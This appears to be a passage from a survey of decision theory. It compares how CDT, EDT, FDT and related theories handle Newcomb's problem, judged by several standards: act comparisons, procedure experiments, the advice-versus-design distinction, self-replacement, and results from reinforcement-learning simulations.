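The two problems differ, but the difference gives FDT's defenders less support than they need. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor rewards a disposition to do something the player can do in that problem, whereas in the Revenge the demon looks for an act the player cannot perform there. It is reasonable to exclude the Revenge when asking how well a theory handles the problem at hand. But the argument from riches is often about which disposition is more profitable, and a disposition lasts from one problem to the next. With a perfect predictor, being a one-boxer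 gains $999,000 in each original problem and loses $1,000,000 in each Revenge, so it is profitable overall only if the original problem is at least slightly more common.

One reader of Schwarz's post thinks the disposition to one-box is rewarded far more often than it is punished, because people constantly decide whom to trust by judging character, while vengeful demons are rare. This is plausible, but it makes the case for one-boxing depend on what the world is like. Schwarz also doubts that everyday trust supports FDT. People care about their integrity, their reputation and one another, so a follower of CDT may have ordinary reasons to be trustworthy.

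### Standards that compare acts

In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow looks for a fair comparison through a dialogue between Erica, who took one box, and Chloe, who took both. Chloe reminds Erica of Fred, who once saw $1 million in a transparent box and left the extra $1,000 behind. He ended up richer than Erica, who had found her box empty in that game. Erica thinks Fred chose badly, and says his winnings prove nothing because he had different evidence. Chloe replies that Erica's winnings prove nothing either, because Erica had more money in front of her than Chloe did.

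Chloe proposes comparing the two acts over a long run in which the opaque box is full equally often for each. The table gives the average winnings when R is 0.9.

| How often the opaque box is full | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, as a one-boxer would expect | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| 10%, as a two-boxer would expect | $100,000 | $101,000 |

Erica compares the $900,000 in the first row with the $101,000 in the second. Chloe compares the two acts within each row, as in the test for ratifiability, and finds that two-boxing always yields $1,000 more.

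Chloe's standard has a problem in another case. Suppose there are two doors, and a predictor that is right 80% of the time puts $100 behind whichever door it expects the player not to choose. Someone who chooses the black door wins $20 on average, but would have won $80 by choosing white in the same long run. The same holds with the colours reversed, so both choices fail the standard. Chloe then compares strategies that mix the two choices, with the money behind each door half the time, and calculates that an even mixture is worth $50. Erica points out that if the player decides by a mental coin toss, a predictor that can foresee the result will still keep her average winnings to $20. Chloe eventually settles on a new causal theory, on which a person's rationality is shown by how much wealth she creates over the long run, not by how much she has.

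Greene makes the choice of standard explicit by treating decision theory as an experimental science, in which a researcher has to decide what to vary and what to hold constant. If she varies the act and holds constant everything it can't influence, including the prediction, two-boxers come out $1,000 ahead. Greene illustrates this with Joyce's version of the problem. On Friday, a psychologist pays a million dollars into your bank account if he expects you to refuse a $1,000 bill that he will offer you on Monday. When he offers it, refusing can't change your balance.

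If the researcher lets the prediction vary with the act, one-boxers win far more than two-boxers, as EDT implies. Greene observes that this experiment would measure the correlation between the act and the winnings instead of the act's effect on them. A follower of EDT can accept this, because they already deny that rational choice depends on effects.

### Standards that compare procedures

The experiment can also vary the decision theory. The researcher assigns each person a theory, lets the predictor examine them, and records what they win. In this version, people whose theory recommends one-boxing tend to get the million, partly because of that theory. Greene therefore thinks the two camps disagree more about what to vary than about how to calculate expected utility.

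He favours testing theories. Once the experiment has removed differences in ability, belief and luck, he finds it odd to call a person's rationality a handicap. He draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who judged rules by their results. For example, if two people win a prize for naming the same side of a coin, choosing at random works half the time. Most people say heads and do better, although no standard axiom requires it.

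One-boxing doesn't meet this standard in every version of the problem. Greene's experiment starts when a person can first adopt a theory. If the predictor acted before she was born, no theory she adopts can affect what it did, and the experiment would test whatever produces such agents rather than their own rationality. In the smoking lesion problem, neither a person's act nor her theory affects the lesion, so she should smoke.

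Greene also criticizes earlier theories that aimed at success. David Gauthier proposed following whatever plan was best at some earlier time, but didn't specify the time. Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" sticks to her resolutions, but she can't have made one if she hears of the game only after the prediction. Meacham's rule relies on the agent's initial probabilities, and it is unclear how likely it is, given those probabilities, that the prediction has not yet been made.

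Sjölander expresses the comparison of procedures as a formula. He imagines a policy-maker who could impose one decision theory on a whole population, perhaps through education, and scores each theory by the average utility that would result. He also proposes personal decision theory, under which each agent chooses the act that she expects would give her the most utility if she performed it, whereas CDT and EDT, in his framework, use averages for the population.

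Suppose smoking would be good for 60% of people and bad for 40%, and each person gains 1 unit by making the choice that suits her. If everyone follows CDT in Sjölander's sense, everyone smokes and the average gain is 0.6. If everyone follows personal decision theory and judges her own case correctly, the average gain is 1. Sjölander suspects that some writers already understand CDT in this personal way. A follower of CDT who uses everything she knows about herself will come close to following personal decision theory.

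He proves that personal decision theory scores at least as well as any other if the agents' beliefs are correct and a theory affects utility only through the acts it recommends. CDT likewise scores at least as well as any theory that gives everyone the same advice. Newcomb's problem can break the second condition, because the theory a person follows may also affect the prediction. CDT and personal decision theory both recommend two boxes there. Assuming that the predictor treats their followers alike, the score of a theory that gives everyone the same advice is

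$1,000 × P(two-boxing) + $1,000,000 × P(full),

where both probabilities are those that would hold if the policy-maker imposed the theory. Let Δ be the amount by which P(full) would be higher under EDT than under CDT. If the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing, EDT scores higher when Δ is more than 0.001, and CDT scores higher when it is less.

EDT's condition for one-boxing has the same threshold, but it compares people who actually choose differently, whereas Δ concerns what would happen if the policy-maker changed people's theory. The two can differ greatly, as Neal's statistical predictor with two categories shows. It looks only at categories and fills about 31% of the boxes, yet one-boxers average far more than two-boxers. If it keeps using its old records, making everyone one-box would yield about $311,000 each, and making everyone two-box would yield $1,000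 more, so the one-boxers' larger winnings would not show which theory the policy-maker should promote. If the predictor later collected new records, the imposed theory would affect its forecasts and Δ would rise.

### Advice and design

A decision theory can serve as advice or as a design. An adviser takes a person's beliefs and available acts as given and recommends one of those acts. A designer wants to know how a procedure would perform once installed in an agent. To test a procedure in transparent Newcomb, the designer has to run it at least twice, once so that the predictor can find out how it responds to a full box and once to make the actual choice.

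An adviser who meets a player in front of a full box has no obvious reason to tell her to leave the $1,000, although a designer has a very good reason to build an agent that leaves it. A defender of CDT can accept both points and say that decision theory is about what to advise, while designing agents is engineering.

The design view also suggests checking whether the agent's beliefs about the problem are true, because if they are false, its poor results may not be the procedure's fault. The smoking lesion fails this check, because installing CDT in everyone who enjoys smoking would remove the correlation, as would having everyone follow EDT. Transparent Newcomb passes, because the designer can run any procedure on a full box and work out what follows. Lewis would object that decision theory should also advise people who don't know themselves well, but a designer has no reason to give an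 agent that ignorance.

If the designer scores procedures by average payoff, UDT does well almost by definition, since it chooses the policy with the highest average. However, the designer must also supply a prior. It may be impossible to infer that prior from the agent's current beliefs, whereas CDT and EDT need only those beliefs.

### Would a theory replace itself?

Another test is whether a theory would recommend its own replacement. Before the prediction, a follower of CDT would pay to bind herself to one-boxing. If she could rewrite her whole decision procedure, she would choose one that one-boxes when the predictor examines her after the change, but still takes both boxes when the predictor examined her before it, because she would see no gain in one-boxing then. CDT therefore recommends replacing itself, but not with FDT, which one-boxes in both cases.

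*Functional Decision Theory* illustrates the test with a blackmailer who has written a program that will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim sends $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Followers of CDT and EDT pay when the blackmail letter arrives, though they would gladly have committed beforehand to refusing. A follower of FDT refuses, as long as the blackmailer rarely threatens people who would refuse. Even after receiving the letter, the FDT follower doesn't want to switch to CDT, because she treats the switch as something the blackmailer could have predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares say they know of no fair problem in which FDT recommends replacing itself.

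The restriction to fair problems is necessary because if a mind reader offered a million to anyone who followed EDT, a follower of FDT who wanted the money would switch to EDT if she could. A defender of CDT can also deny that failing the test is a fault, since it may be rational to make yourself into someone who will later choose irrationally.

Passing the test doesn't prove much either. A follower of the alphabetical rule, choosing between "keep" and "replace", would keep the rule because "keep" comes first. The test evaluates each theory by that theory's own standards, so it can reveal an internal conflict but can't show that a theory without one is correct.

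### What a learning program's score can show

Computer experiments might seem a more neutral test. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests a reinforcement learner, a program that chooses acts and adjusts to the rewards it receives, on Newcomb's problem. An infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for them. Where it has none, it considers a set of possible worlds and picks the policy whose worst result across them is best.

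In their version, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent's policy is to one-box with some probability p. The predictor reads the policy and predicts one-boxing with probability

p × (2R − 1) + (1 − R).

R, the predictor's accuracy for an agent that always makes the same choice, runs from 0.5 to 1. Raising p from 0 (always two-boxing) to 1 (always one-boxing) adds 10 × (2R − 1) dollars to the expected contents of the opaque box and gives up $1, so one-boxing is better when R is above 0.55. When R is 0.9, always one-boxing averages $9 and always two-boxing averages $2. When R is 0.5, one-boxing averages $5 and two-boxing $6. Over 1,000 episodes, the simulated agent consistently chose the better policy, switching from two-boxing to one-boxing at R = 0.55.

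Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and a model in which the prediction depends on the policy, so it had nothing to learn in this test. They don't report running a classical learner on Newcomb's problem, and they compare the agent with CDT and EDT only by argument. They concede that EDT also one-boxes here, but say it does so for the wrong reason. The agent's score can't support that claim, because an agent that one-boxes for the wrong reason gets the same money. The score shows that the agent finds the best policy when the prediction depends on the policy, and two-boxers already accept that one-boxing is the best policy to have in that case.

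They did run classical learners on other problems, where which agent did better depended on the environment. In one problem, the agent repeatedly chose between two arms of a slot machine that paid 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm also had a small chance of costing 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky but the Bayesian learner's prior gave a risky world a probability of 1%, its median shortfall from the best policy was 609.6, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. With an accurate prior, the Bayesian learner's shortfall was also 9.6. When 99% of worlds were safe and the prior was accurate, the Bayesian learner's shortfall was 0.4 and the infra-Bayesian agent's was 39.6.

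A learner that isn't told how the predictor works may never find the winning policy in Newcomb's problem. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by James Bell and others that learners which estimate the value of each act can settle only on ratifiable policies, and two-boxing is the only ratifiable act in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the opaque box holds $10 or nothing, the other box holds $1, and such a learner starts by choosing at random. A perfect predictor reads its policy but not the outcome of each random choice, so the opaque box is full half the time whichever act the learner performs. One-boxing then averages $5 and two-boxing $6. Because two-boxing earns $1 more at every stage, the learner shifts towards it, and the predictor fills the box less often. Eventually the learner always takes both boxes and gets $1 a game, although it would get $10 by always one-boxing.
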